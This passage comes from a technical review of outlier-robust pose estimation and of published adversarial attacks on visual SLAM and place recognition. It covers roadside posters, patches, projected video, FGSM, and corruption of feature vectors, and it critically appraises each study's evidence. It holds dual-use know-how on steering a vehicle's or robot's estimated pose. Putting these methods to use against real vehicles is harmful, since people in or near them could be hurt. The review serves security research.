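Because $w_i^2 = w_i$, the first term equals $(w_i y_i - u_i)^2$ with $u_i = w_i x$. The objective and constraints are now quadratic in the list of numbers $v = (1, x, w_1, \dots, u_1, \dots)$. Any quadratic function of $v$ is a linear function of the matrix $Z = vv^\top$, which contains all products of two entries of $v$. $Z$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, and it has rank one. Only the rank constraint makes the problem non-convex. Shor's relaxation drops this constraint, leaving a semidefinite programme, which software can solve to its global minimum in polynomial time.

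The relaxed problem allows every solution of the original and others too, so its minimum is a lower bound on the original loss. If its solution has rank one, the optimal estimate can be recovered from it. Otherwise, the lower bound still limits how far any candidate's loss could be above the minimum. The hardness theorem implies that the relaxation cannot be exact in every case. According to Rosen and colleagues, the relaxations used for SLAM without outliers are exact as long as the noise is not too large, and software can check afterwards whether they were.

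The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of matches. With 100 matches and a pose written as 12 numbers, $v$ has 1,313 entries and $Z$ has about 860,000 distinct entries. Antonante and colleagues therefore recommend computing an estimate with a fast method, such as GNC, and using a certifier only to check it, which is feasible for larger problems. In the leverage example, such a check on the truncated loss could not certify the 0.3 metres, because a much better estimate exists.

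In their 2026 work on certifiable factor graphs, Xu and colleagues instead apply certificates to step 3 of GNC, the weighted fit. A factor graph is a diagram that links each measurement in an estimation problem to the few poses and landmarks it depends on, and widely used SLAM software takes its problems in this form. The weighted fit is itself non-convex when the unknowns include rotations, so an ordinary solver can get stuck in a local minimum. Xu and colleagues replace the ordinary solver with one that certifies each fit.

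They write the fit as a quadratic problem in a matrix $X$ that holds all the poses, with the loss $\langle Q, XX^\top\rangle$ and constraints $\langle A_i, XX^\top\rangle = b_i$. (The brackets mean that corresponding entries are multiplied and added up.) A fast local solver finds a candidate $Y$ with a few extra columns, and from it the software computes multipliers $\lambda_i$ and the certificate matrix

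$$S = Q + \sum_i \lambda_i A_i .$$

If $S$ has no negative eigenvalue, the candidate is optimal for the relaxed problem. The reason takes one line. For every $Z$ that meets the constraints,

$$\langle Q, Z\rangle = \langle S, Z\rangle - \sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;\ge\; -\sum_i \lambda_i b_i ,$$

and the candidate reaches this bound, because $SY = 0$ at any point where the local solver can stop. If $S$ does have a negative eigenvalue, its eigenvector shows the solver a direction in which the loss falls once $Y$ has another column, and the search continues from there.

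Xu and colleagues tested this on a pose graph and on a SLAM problem with trees as landmarks, running ten trials each with 10%, 20% and 30% random outliers. On the pose graph, their method started from random poses and was about as accurate as ordinary GNC with a good starting point from odometry, and it varied less between trials. On the landmark problem it was consistently more accurate. It was also slower. In the pose graph trials they examined more closely, the gap between the loss and its lower bound shrank towards zero as GNC finished sorting the matches.

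This certificate checks that each fit is the best one for its weights, but it doesn't check the weights themselves. In the leverage example, GNC's last fit gives the planted point a weight of 1 and the nine genuine points a weight of 0. The best fit with those weights is 0.3 metres, and the certificate would confirm it.

### A certified false pose

If a solver certifies the whole truncated loss, neither the fit nor the weights can be wrong. The three measurements 0, 0 and 4 are few enough that one can construct a certificate by hand.

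An estimate that accepts both the measurement at 4 and a given measurement at 0 has squared residuals totalling at least $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$. An estimate that rejects either of them has a loss of at least 6.66. The total loss is therefore never below 6.66, and the estimate 0 is optimal because it has exactly this loss.

If the adversary controls two of the three measurements, they are 0, 4 and 4. The same pair proves the same lower bound, but now the estimate 4 reaches it. The certificate for this false value is as valid as the earlier one for the true value, because it depends on the distances between the measurements and not on which one is honest.

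This can happen even when most matches are honest. In the earlier example of a vehicle with eight features, five respond only to forward position and three only to sideways position. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, and an adversary plants two of the sideways features so that both indicate a position 20 centimetres to the side. For simplicity, the honest features have no error. The true pose rejects the two planted features and has an objective value of 13.3, while the false pose rejects only the honest sideways feature and has a value of 6.66, which is the minimum by the pair argument. The certified pose is therefore off by twice the tolerance for a passenger car, although six of the eight features are honest.

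### Conditions for a bounded error

A certificate becomes a statement about the true pose only with further assumptions about the honest measurements. A short argument shows which ones. Suppose that $k$ of $N$ measurements are false, that every honest one is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and that the software finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the most measurements to within $\varepsilon$. The true state $x_0$ fits at least $N - k$ measurements, so $\hat{x}$ fits at least as many. No more than $k$ of those are false, which leaves at least $N - 2k$ honest measurements that both states fit. On each of these, the predictions of the two states differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. For a linear model it follows that

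$$\lVert \hat{x} - x_0 \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt{N-2k}}{\sigma_{\min}} ,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest change that a unit change in the state can produce in any set of $N - 2k$ honest measurements. The bound requires an honest majority, and it also requires that every such set determine the whole state.

With one false feature among the eight, the two states share at least six honest features. Only five features respond to forward position, so at least one of the six responds to sideways position. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 centimetres, that feature limits the sideways error to 10 centimetres. With two false features, the states may share only four honest features, all of which may respond to forward position, so the sideways error has no bound. This agrees with the breakdown point of two that the 2009 method gives for this vehicle.

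Luca Carlone, who co-wrote the hardness results, calls conditions of this kind an estimation contract in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (2022). The estimate is guaranteed to be close to the truth only if the input satisfies the contract. He adapts results from robust statistics to rotations and poses, and to the usual case where the number of outliers is unknown.

When well under half of the measurements are false, the guarantee requires hypercontractivity. Roughly, this means that a few uncorrupted measurements may not carry most of the information in any direction. The 
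condition compares higher powers of the measurements' sensitivities with the mean square. A scene with nine points at 20 metres and one at 2 metres does badly on this measure, because the near point accounts for over 90% of the total squared sensitivity to a sideways shift. An adversary who corrupts that point removes nearly all of the camera's information about the shift.

A contract is hard to use on the road because it concerns the honest measurements, which the vehicle cannot identify. Software can test whether its matches as a whole are well spread, but an adversary can plant features that improve the spread, so the test can pass even when the honest matches are poorly spread.

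### When most measurements are false

When most measurements are false, no method can guarantee a single accurate estimate. List-decodable learning, a 2017 approach summarised by Lai and Bayraktar, instead returns a list of estimates and guarantees that at least one is accurate. It assumes only that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is uncorrupted.

The list can be short. In the lane example, six features are planted at 2.0 metres and four genuine ones lie near 0. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, a candidate needs the support of at least four features. No feature supports both positions, so the list can contain at most two candidates ($1/0.4 = 2.5$, rounded down). It contains 0 and 2.0 metres, whereas truncated least squares would have returned only 2.0 metres, with a certificate.

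This count fails when one measurement can support many candidates. In the vehicle with eight features, the five forward features are consistent with every sideways position. If a candidate needs support from half the features, every sideways position qualifies and the list is infinite. Carlone's contract for this case therefore requires anti-concentration, which means only a small share of the honest measurements may have a sensitivity near zero in any given direction. A straight road whose features mostly constrain one direction would violate this requirement.

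A vehicle has to drive according to one pose, so it needs a way to choose from the list. The 2017 work also considers using a small set of trusted data for this, an approach Lai and Bayraktar call semi-verified learning. In the lane example, a single trusted measurement accurate to half a metre would be enough to choose between 0 and 2.0 metres, provided it came from a source outside the adversary's control. The motion prediction qualifies only if the earlier images used to make it were free of planted features.

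## Physical attacks on feature-based visual SLAM, 2022 to 2025

The theory assumes that an adversary has directly falsified some of the measurements. A roadside adversary can change only the scene. The front end then detects features, matches them and discards some of the matches. Since 2022, several groups have tested whether features from planted objects can pass through these steps and corrupt the pose estimate.

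### Two places that look the same

Loop closure was an early target, because a single error there can distort the whole map. To find a loop, the software usually compares a compact summary of the current image with summaries of earlier ones. *AEROS* (2021) notes that different places can look alike, so a candidate loop needs further checks. In the ORB-SLAM family, these include whether enough individual features match and whether their geometry agrees.

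Roboticists call this confusion of places perceptual aliasing. It is hard for robust statistics to handle because the errors agree with one another. *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018) points out that aliasing creates large numbers of mutually consistent outliers. For example, a car passing a row of similar-looking houses may get a series of false matches that all place it on the same wrong street.

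A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose a car has driven 1,000 metres, and the software has measured each metre with a standard error of 5 centimetres. A false loop closure now puts the car 20 metres from its true position. To satisfy the closure, the back end has to spread 20 metres over 1,000 measurements, which changes each one by 2 centimetres, or 0.4 standard deviations. The squared residuals then add up to 1,000 × 0.4² = 160. Under a truncated loss with a cut-off of three standard deviations, rejecting a closure costs 9, so the back end rejects a single false closure. Rejecting 18 of them costs 162, and the distorted map now has the lower loss, although no single measurement in it looks wrong. If the false position were 100 metres away, it would take 445 closures. (The calculation treats the road as a line and each closure as independent evidence. Lajoie and colleagues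 avoid the second assumption by modelling the correlation between outliers.)

Ikram, Khaliq, Anjum and Hussain used perceptual aliasing as an attack in *Perceptual Aliasing++* (2022). According to Xu and colleagues, whose SLAMTricker attack is described below, a simple patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks and caused false loop closures indoors. This is probably because a geometric check rejects features that look alike but are arranged differently. Two copies of one picture have the same features in the same arrangement, so they pass. Chen and colleagues object that people would easily notice the pictures.

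In *SoK*, a 2022 review of sensor spoofing (not the review of attacks on AI components with the same short title), Xu and colleagues tried to make ORB-SLAM2 confuse a T-junction with a straight road. They added patches to both places and moved a few small objects from one to the other. This produced 34 pairs of matching features, enough to meet ORB-SLAM2's requirements for a loop closure. The test covered only two keyframes, so it does not show how often a moving car would confuse the two places at other viewing angles and in other lighting.

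### Repeated texture beside the road

Chen and colleagues instead attacked the matching between consecutive frames. Their attack is based on two weaknesses of the front end, which selects features for their contrast without checking whether they are trustworthy and has difficulty distinguishing similar patches.

In a first experiment, researchers put a board with a repeated pattern at the roadside and drove past it with ORB-SLAM2 running. The detector found many features on the board. Features elsewhere in the image matched correctly from frame to frame, but those on the board did not, even though RANSAC was filtering the matches.

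The theory of robust estimation suggests two reasons why such mismatches survive. First, if the software matches a feature to its neighbour in a repeating pattern, the error is only as large as the gap between them, so it can fall within RANSAC's tolerance or in the moderate range where a robust loss still gives a measurement considerable influence. Second, if the software matches many features to the next copy in the same direction, the errors agree with one another, as with repeated windows on a façade. Random disturbances lack both properties. When Chen and colleagues changed the brightness of randomly chosen pixels, ORB-SLAM2 seldom picked those pixels as features, and its map stayed the same.

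In the actual attack, a neural network hid the disruptive texture in ordinary advertising posters and adapted it to images of the chosen place. Without this adaptation, the posters had only a slight effect. The adversary in this study knows which SLAM system the victim uses, owns the same hardware and has filmed the place beforehand, but cannot see the victim's camera images.

The researchers mounted a camera on a BMW X3 and tested five SLAM systems: ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3, DynaSLAM, pl-SVO and SVO Pro. The two SVO systems partly track image brightness directly instead of relying on descriptors. The car drove routes of 20 to 80 metres at five places, and a satellite receiver with real-time kinematic correction, which is normally accurate to centimetres, supplied the true path. (Chen and colleagues do not explain how satellite positioning worked in the parking garage.)

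The researchers also drove a small robot indoors past real patches and ran the SLAM systems on recorded drives into which they had pasted patches. The table gives the RMSE of ORB-SLAM3 on the car, followed by the largest relative increase in each of these other tests.

| Test | System | Without attack | With attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, campus | ORB-SLAM3 | 10.17 m | 14.40 m | 1.4 |
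| Car, rural area | ORB-SLAM3 | 13.92 m | 25.40 m | 1.8 |
| Car, warehouse | ORB-SLAM3 | 11.51 m | 20.19 m | 1.8 |
| Car, city centre | ORB-SLAM3 | 9.92 m | 14.22 m | 1.4 |
| Car, parking garage | ORB-SLAM3 | 7.55 m | 13.09 m | 1.7 |
| Robot, corridor | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.52 m | 7.02 m | 4.6 |
| Recorded city drive, pasted patches | DynaSLAM | 3.25 m | 23.20 m | 7.1 |

The car tests covered 25 combinations of five systems and five places. The error grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4 in 22 of them, and the system lost track of its pose in the other three. Lost tracking can be less dangerous than a wrong pose, because the software detects the failure and the vehicle can slow down.

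### An error of 14 metres before the attack

In the rural area, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 13.92 metres even without an attack. The route was at most 80 metres long, so the error was at least 17% of the distance driven. Chen and colleagues stress the danger by comparing the errors under attack with a lane width of 3.7 metres. But in the main tests at the five places, the smallest error without an attack was 7.20 metres, for ORB-SLAM2 in the garage. That is almost twice the lane width, so a car steering by any of these systems there would have left its lane even without an attack.

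These tests therefore show that patches can make a poor estimate worse, but not what the patches would do to a system that is normally accurate to 10 centimetres. Such a system would be off by 18 centimetres if the attack multiplies the existing error by 1.8, but by metres if the attack adds a fixed amount.

Separate tests on the car, in varied weather, light and traffic, point towards the second possibility. In sunny weather, ORB-SLAM3 had an error of only 2.59 metres without patches and 9.40 metres with them. With fewer than five moving objects in the scene, the error rose from 3.26 to 16.06 metres. In these conditions the attack added 7 to 13 metres to a much better starting point. With more than ten moving objects, it added less than a metre to an error of 13.20 metres, perhaps because the objects hid the patches. Heavy rain defeated three of the five systems without any help from an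 adversary. (Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, have since built a framework that adds fog or rain of a chosen severity to recorded data, so that researchers can measure such effects separately.)

Chen and colleagues do not explain the large errors that occurred without an attack. The camera may be part of the cause. It is a structured-light model, which measures depth by projecting an infrared pattern that sunlight can drown out. However, they do not say whether the SLAM systems used its depth data.

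Variation between tests is a greater problem. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack at some of the same places to evaluate a defence that checks for abnormal texture. In the main garage tests, pl-SVO had an error of 13.32 metres without an attack and 21.51 metres with one. In the later tests, its error under attack was 4.09 metres, less than a third of its earlier error without an attack. DynaSLAM's later error under attack in the garage was 7.45 metres, also below its earlier 8.10 metres without an attack. Different conditions in the two sets of runs evidently changed the error by as much as the attack is supposed to. Chen and colleagues give neither the number of runs behind each average nor their spread, so a ratio of 1.4 at a single place is weak evidence.

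The study also reports no control runs past the same billboards with unaltered posters. It compares attacked runs only with runs without an attack. An ordinary high-contrast poster also attracts features, which may account for some of the increase in error. Still, the error rose in all 22 combinations where the software kept tracking, which would be very unlikely if the billboards had no effect.

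The robot test gives better evidence because the robot's errors were smaller before the attack. In the corridor, on a route of at most 20 metres, a radio positioning system measured ORB-SLAM3's error at 1.52 metres without patches and 7.02 metres with them. The largest error under attack was 19.27 metres, which put the robot outside the building on its own map.

For safety reasons, Chen and colleagues used the robot instead of the car to test what happens when the false estimate controls the steering. The robot had to reach a point 8.5 metres away along a corridor 2 metres wide, and without a patch it drove there in a straight line. With a patch on a rubbish bin, ORB-SLAM3 mapped the corridor as curved, and the robot turned into the wall. This is the study's most direct evidence of physical harm, though it appears to be a single demonstration.

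Chen and colleagues' abstract reports localisation errors of "up to 713%". This matches the last row of the table, where the error rises from 3.25 to 23.20 metres. The percentage is therefore the ratio of the two errors (7.14), and the increase is about 614%. *Visible Light Communication Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle vSLAM Systems*, a master's thesis by Alagappan (2024), cites the study for mistakes "over seven times higher than usual" but does not mention that the researchers had edited the patches into a recording. The recording was a drive from KITTI, a widely used collection of data from a car with cameras. A patch added this way does not have to withstand printing, glare or motion blur. On the real car, the largest ratio was 4.9, for ORB-SLAM3 in the test with fewer than five moving objects.

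### Choosing the false pose

An adversary who uses repeated texture can degrade the position estimate but cannot choose the resulting position. SLAMTricker, which Xu and colleagues presented at the security conference ACSAC in 2025, aims to produce an outcome the adversary chooses. The adversary first records the victim's route and searches the images for moments when the estimate depends on a few closely grouped features, because one object can then affect a large share of them. When features are scattered across the image, the adversary would need objects in many places, which Xu and colleagues consider impractical.

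The first of the attack's four targets is pose tracking. The adversary makes many features shift in the same direction, which creates an illusion of motion like the one passengers on a stationary train experience when the train on the next track moves off.

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and its software matches 100 features to its map. Sixty of them are on a lorry that was standing still when the software mapped it but is now moving slowly to the right. For simplicity, this example treats all movement in the image as rotation of the camera. The lorry's features move half a pixel per frame, which is within ordinary noise, and the least-squares estimate moves 60% as far. After eight frames, the features have moved 4 pixels and the estimate has moved 2.4. The residuals are 1.6 pixels for the lorry's features and 2.4 pixels for the other 40. With a cut-off of 2.5 pixels, all 100 still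 count as inliers.

In the ninth frame, the genuine features reach a residual of 2.7 pixels, while those on the lorry reach only 1.8. The back end discards the genuine features, and the estimate jumps to follow the lorry completely. The rule has worked as designed, since it kept the larger group of mutually consistent features. Sorting the matches by rotation does not help, because features that slide sideways together do not rotate relative to one another. If the 60 features had moved in random directions, their effects would mostly have cancelled out.

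The error may not last. When the software stores a new keyframe, local bundle adjustment combines it with earlier keyframes, some of which show the same points before the lorry moved. These older observations still fit the true pose and can pull the estimate back towards it. Xu and colleagues therefore consider a stationary vehicle especially vulnerable, because its view hardly changes and the software stores few keyframes. They cite typical red lights of 60 to 90 seconds, or 600 to 900 frames at KITTI's ten frames per second. A correction also comes too late if the vehicle has already acted on the false pose, and it can fail if the planted features have become map points that bundle adjustment tries to fit.

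The second target is relocalisation, the search for a lost pose. The adversary hides features until too few matches remain for tracking. A vehicle that has to stop or slow down to find its position could be hit from behind, even though the attack produces no false pose.

The third target is the set of map points. Hiding good features for a while can make the software permanently drop them from the map, and steadily showing it false features can make it add them.

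The fourth target is loop closure. As in the earlier work, the adversary makes two places look alike, but first searches the route for places that are already similar, so that small additions are enough. The adversary has the clearest control over the result with this target, because they choose where the vehicle will wrongly locate itself. According to Xu and colleagues, making the software miss a true loop is harder, because later keyframes provide further chances to detect it.

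### From edited feature lists to objects in the scene

Xu and colleagues tested these ideas at three levels of realism, and the results support different conclusions.

At the first level, Xu and colleagues changed the extracted features in the software. On a KITTI drive with a stop at a junction, shifting a random subset of features slightly to the right over 50 consecutive frames produced a large error in the estimated path. Deleting most features made tracking fail. These tests measure how sensitive the back end is, but an attacker would already need access to the computer to make such changes, which they call impractical in the real world.

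At the second level, the changes are objects in recorded images, such as a lorry with patches or a white van. The recordings already existed, so the researchers must have added the objects afterwards. On a suburban highway in KITTI, one object hid 7 of the 16 usable matches, and the remaining 9 were too few to continue tracking. In another test on the same highway, a van cut the map points in a keyframe from 56 to 21. For the loop-closure attack, the researchers added a lorry with patches to two similar junctions in 4Seasons, a collection of drives in different seasons and weather, and the software placed the vehicle at the wrong junction.

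They repeated each attack 20 times on each of four datasets with ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM and ORB-SLAM3. KITTI and 4Seasons come from road vehicles, while EuRoC comes from a small drone in a machine hall and TUM from indoor recordings. The success rates appear only as bars in a chart, without percentages, but Xu and colleagues describe the pattern:

| Target | Success across the four datasets |
|---|---|
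| Pose tracking | Similar on all four |
| Relocalisation | Varies; easiest in EuRoC, where most map points lie on a few bright windows in a dark hall |
| Map points | High on all four |
| Loop closure | Harder in EuRoC and TUM, where few places look alike |

These rates measure different things. For map points, success means that the number of points falls, whether or not the pose changes much. Even for pose tracking, Xu and colleagues do not report the distance between the false pose the adversary wanted and the one the software returned. The tests support the claim that an adversary can steer the estimate in a direction or to a look-alike place, but they do not show that an adversary can put a car at a precise offset, such as half a metre to the left.

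At the third level, a ground robot with a GoPro camera ran ORB-SLAM3 while driving through real scenes that the researchers had altered. In the tracking test, they projected a picture of a tree onto a wall and moved it sideways once the software had added the tree to its map. The software's estimate of the robot's position shifted too, and the robot hit a wall while trying to correct its course. In the relocalisation test, a second robot carrying white paper drove in front of the first and blocked almost all the features from its view. The first robot took about 12 seconds to find its position again. In the loop-closure test, the same marked whiteboard appeared in two similar stretches of corridor, and the software still placed the robot in the first stretch when it had reached the second.

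The robot test on map points is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues placed new objects in front of bare walls before the robot's second pass, and the software then failed to recognise the loop. But *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* reports that the software often misses a large fraction of true loops on KITTI and TUM without any attack. The missed loop is evidence that the attack worked only if the software reliably closes the same loop without the objects.

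Xu and colleagues also varied the image resolution, the speed and the route, and had a person walk in front of the robot. The tracking attack succeeded under all these changes, which they attribute to the attack depending on the share of map points affected rather than the number. The relocalisation attack worked better when the map held fewer points. The speed results need some caution because the researchers simulated faster driving by dropping frames from a slow recording, which leaves out the motion blur of a faster drive.

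None of the robot tests involved a car on a road. Xu and colleagues say the attack still needs testing in strong sunlight, rain and crowded scenes, and they expect it to weaken if the victim leaves the predicted route.

### Projected video and a drone

A video can shift features in one direction for as long as it plays, whereas a lorry or a second robot can do so only briefly. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress paper, describes one such video attack, called Phantom Path. A projector shows a high-contrast pattern moving steadily in one direction, and ORB-SLAM3 estimates that the camera is moving in the opposite direction.

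The attack needs features that are easy to tell apart, unlike Chen and colleagues' ambiguous texture, so that the software matches them correctly from frame to frame. Every match can then correctly link two images of the same patch, but the software wrongly treats the patch as stationary. RANSAC and robust losses discount matches that disagree with the rest, and if the video fills most of the view, those are the matches from the real background.

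In the first tests, a camera stood still in front of a screen for 30 seconds. The estimated position moved by up to 125 metres in simulation and by up to 252 metres, the paper's headline result, with a real camera and projector. The effect was similar at noon and at night.

In the simulated tests, the attack's effect depended strongly on how much of the view the screen filled. With the most feature-rich pattern, the estimate moved by 81 metres when the screen filled 54% of the view, but by only 13 metres, with tracking lost, when it filled 46%. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens when the screen fills less than about half the view. This is what one would expect from a majority rule, but the boundary is not sharp. A second pattern still moved the estimate by 93 metres at 46%, and failed only at 39%. The screen's share of the view is also only a rough guide to its share of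 the features, since a busy pattern yields more features than a plain wall.

The figure of 252 metres is a poor guide to how far a vehicle would go off course. A single camera cannot measure the scale of its own movement. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an image shift of 15 pixels could come from a movement of 0.3 metres past points 20 metres away, or 3 metres past points 200 metres away. If ORB-SLAM3 worked from the images alone, the scale of the path was partly arbitrary. Ebine and colleagues do not say whether it did, or how they set the scale. The reliable finding is that ORB-SLAM3 estimated steady movement when the camera was stationary.

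They then simulated a complete flight in a warehouse, with ORB-SLAM3 estimating the drone's position and a controller steering it along a path 3 metres above the floor. The video ahead of the drone moved downwards, so the estimated position rose and the controller steered the drone down. With the largest of three screens, 9 by 12 metres, the drone ended about 70 metres below its starting point on the floor. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations. The simulator let the drone pass through the ground, whereas a real drone would have crashed within the first few metres.

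In the simulation, the estimate drives the controls, so each correction moves the vehicle further from its true path while the estimate may look normal. A test on a stationary camera cannot show this effect. Ebine and colleagues used a simplified model of the drone and a controller that they say is not widely adopted, and they have not tested a commercial drone. They say the drone in their scenario must come within about a metre of the projection, and they consider the attack unlikely to work outdoors.

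### Control and realism

The three attacks differ mainly in how much of the image the adversary has to influence and in what that influence achieves.

| | Chen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Ebine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary knows | SLAM system, hardware, images of the place | SLAM system, similar hardware, route | SLAM system, route |
| What the adversary controls | Posters at the roadside | Stickers, objects or projected light | A projected video |
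| Share of features affected | Not reported; posters fill a small part of the view | A large share in selected frames, such as 7 of 16 | Most features, with about half the view or more |
| Control over the outcome | Larger errors or lost tracking, in no chosen direction | A direction of drift or a chosen look-alike place | A direction of drift |
| Most realistic test | Car on short routes; robot steering itself | Robot steering itself | Real camera standing still; flight only in simulation |

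Greater control over the outcome required control over more of the features. In a scene with little texture, a few posters may create enough bad matches to disrupt an estimate. To produce a chosen false pose, the planted features have to be consistent with one another and outweigh the genuine ones, at least in the direction that the adversary wants to change. SLAMTricker makes this practical by waiting until the genuine features are few or close together, and the drone attack does so by filling the camera's view. The car tests, which come closest to ordinary driving, used the attack that gives the adversary the least control over the outcome.

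All three adversaries know which SLAM system the victim runs, and most of the targets belong to the ORB-SLAM family. The results may not carry over to a manufacturer's own software, or to systems that use neural networks for this task. (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *Physical passive patch adversarial attacks on visual odometry systems*, found that patches in the scene can also mislead visual odometry models, but such models have weaknesses of their own.)

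The three studies also reported no tests in which another sensor could contradict the camera. At the red light, wheel sensors would have shown that the car was standing still, regardless of the lorry's movement. They would help less against the false loop closures in the earlier calculation, where the distorted map changes each measured metre by only 2 centimetres, well within the assumed measurement noise.

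## Attacks on learned matching, place recognition and pose networks, 2022 to 2026

ORB-SLAM finds and describes features by fixed rules. Each bit of its descriptor records only which of two pixels is brighter. A slight change in brightness usually flips none of the bits, so it doesn't show an attacker which changes would help. A neural network's output, by contrast, varies smoothly with every pixel value. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate how fast the output changes with each pixel value, called the gradient, and use it to find the most harmful changes.

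A network that outputs the pose directly also leaves the software no matches from which to reject outliers.

### Following the gradient

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If $J$ measures the network's error on an image $x$, the method changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J) .$$

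Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each and keeps the total change to any value within $\epsilon$.

Small FGSM changes can have a large effect because they all push the output the same way. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the output is equally sensitive to each, random noise of size $\epsilon$ mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is only $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times that of changing one value by $\epsilon$. FGSM changes of the same size add up, so their effect is about 388 times that of the noise. Real networks are not this uniform, but the calculation shows why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a designed change of the same strength. Experiments therefore need random changes as a control.

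A roadside attacker cannot alter every pixel of a camera's image. *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues, limited the change to a printed patch that dominates an image classifier's output whatever else is in the scene. The attacker does not need to know the lighting or camera angle in advance.

### Learned features with a geometric back end

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM. This system uses a neural network to find and describe features, and the back end of ORB-SLAM2 for the remaining steps, including the usual geometric checks. They changed the pixels of the input images without access to the feature network, calculating the changes on an unrelated image classifier because a change that misleads one network often misleads others.

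They used five indoor recordings from the TUM collection and altered every frame.

| Recording | Frames without a pose: no attack | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 | Mean error: no attack | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0% | 76% | 77% | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0.72 m |
| Floor | 14% | 27% | 45% | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 0.67 m |
| Desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0.14 m |
| Desk 2 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 96% | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.97 m |
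| Room | 0% | 39% | 39% | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0.67 m |

The usual result is lost tracking. This partly affects the mean errors, because the researchers gave each frame without a pose the last pose the software had found. According to Gkeka and colleagues, the noise differs from frame to frame and moves the features irregularly, which produces false matches. A geometric back end is best at rejecting scattered false matches, but it may then have too few matches left. This protection is incomplete, since in the room recording at ε = 0.05 the mean error rose from 0.16 to 0.52 metres although no frames were lost.

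It is unclear how much of this effect is adversarial. The study reports no control with random noise of equal strength. Changes calculated on three different classifiers had nearly the same effect, which would also be true of ordinary noise. The results are also erratic. Altering only the regions around detected objects in the 360 recording made the software lose 76% of the frames at ε = 0.15 but none at ε = 0.30. DXSLAM, a second system with learned features, is even harder to judge because it lost between 9% and 66% of the frames in four recordings without any attack.

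An adversary can alter fewer frames by choosing when to attack. In the room recording, the researchers altered a frame only if the previous one had taken longer than usual to process, a sign that the software was having trouble. Altering 39% of the frames this way caused a mean error of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 metres when they altered every frame. The software was most vulnerable to changes in the depth images, and it never found a pose when the researchers altered these.

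### Retrieving the wrong place

In place recognition, a network turns each image into a vector of numbers, and the software retrieves the stored image whose vector is closest. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton et al., 2025) compares eight ways to corrupt that vector. Each attack overwrites part of the vector, either in one block or at scattered positions, with one repeated random value, separate random values, values from an earlier camera image, or values from a randomly chosen stored image. The attacker changes the vector inside the software, between the network and the search, and leaves the image unaltered.

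Overwriting 40% of the vector with values from stored images produced by far the largest errors in all three networks tested. Random values did little harm, and values from earlier camera images did only slightly more.

A small calculation shows how a wrong place can rank first. Suppose all vectors have length one, the squared distance between two unrelated places is 2, and changes in light and viewpoint put the current image at a squared distance of 0.8 from the stored image of the same place. The adversary overwrites 40% of the entries in the current image's vector with those of a wrong stored image. The squared distance to that wrong image becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the copied entries match exactly. The squared distance to the correct image becomes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, so the wrong image is the closer match.

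Entries from an earlier camera image match their place less exactly. The distance to that place is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.52, and the correct place is still closer, at 1.28. Random entries resemble no place, so every wrong image stays at a distance of about 2 and the ranking does not change.

In this example, the wrong stored image becomes the best match once the adversary overwrites 37.5% of the entries, and an earlier camera image does so once the share passes one half. Malone and colleagues found a similar threshold when they mixed the attack types, with errors rising sharply as the overwritten share went from 40% to 50%. The stored-image attack did more damage in an office than on a campus, probably because office corridors already look alike.

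They also tested FGSM on the pixels of 3,876 road images from the Oxford RobotCar collection. They computed the changes on one network, MixVPR, then gave the same altered images to three others. The table shows the share of images that the software placed within 3 metres of the correct location.

| Network | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| MixVPR (used to compute the changes) | 86.2% | 24.5% |
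| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% |

The changes transferred only partly to other networks, so an adversary without access to the victim's network would do much less damage. Malone and colleagues used the true locations to design the changes, to see the largest possible effect.

For MixVPR, the mean error rose from 2.86 to 353.5 metres, but the median rose only from 1 to 8 metres. A quarter of the altered images were off by 3 to 8 metres, and a minority by hundreds of metres or more. The smaller errors may be harmless in a complete system, because a stored image taken 8 metres down the same street shows much of the same scene. Feature-matching software can still compute the correct pose from the two images.

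### Attacking the compressed code

*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (Li and Shang, 2026) targets the compression that large databases often apply to stored vectors. The compression method, product quantisation, splits a vector into parts and replaces each part with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. In the paper's main set-up, a vector of 4,096 values is split into eight parts with 256 codebook entries each, so it is stored in 64 bits. A small change that pushes a part across the boundary between two entries gives that part a different code.

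Choosing the nearest entry is an abrupt decision with no useful gradient. Li and Shang therefore replaced it, while designing the attack, with a smooth probability for each entry $c_k$ given the part $f$:

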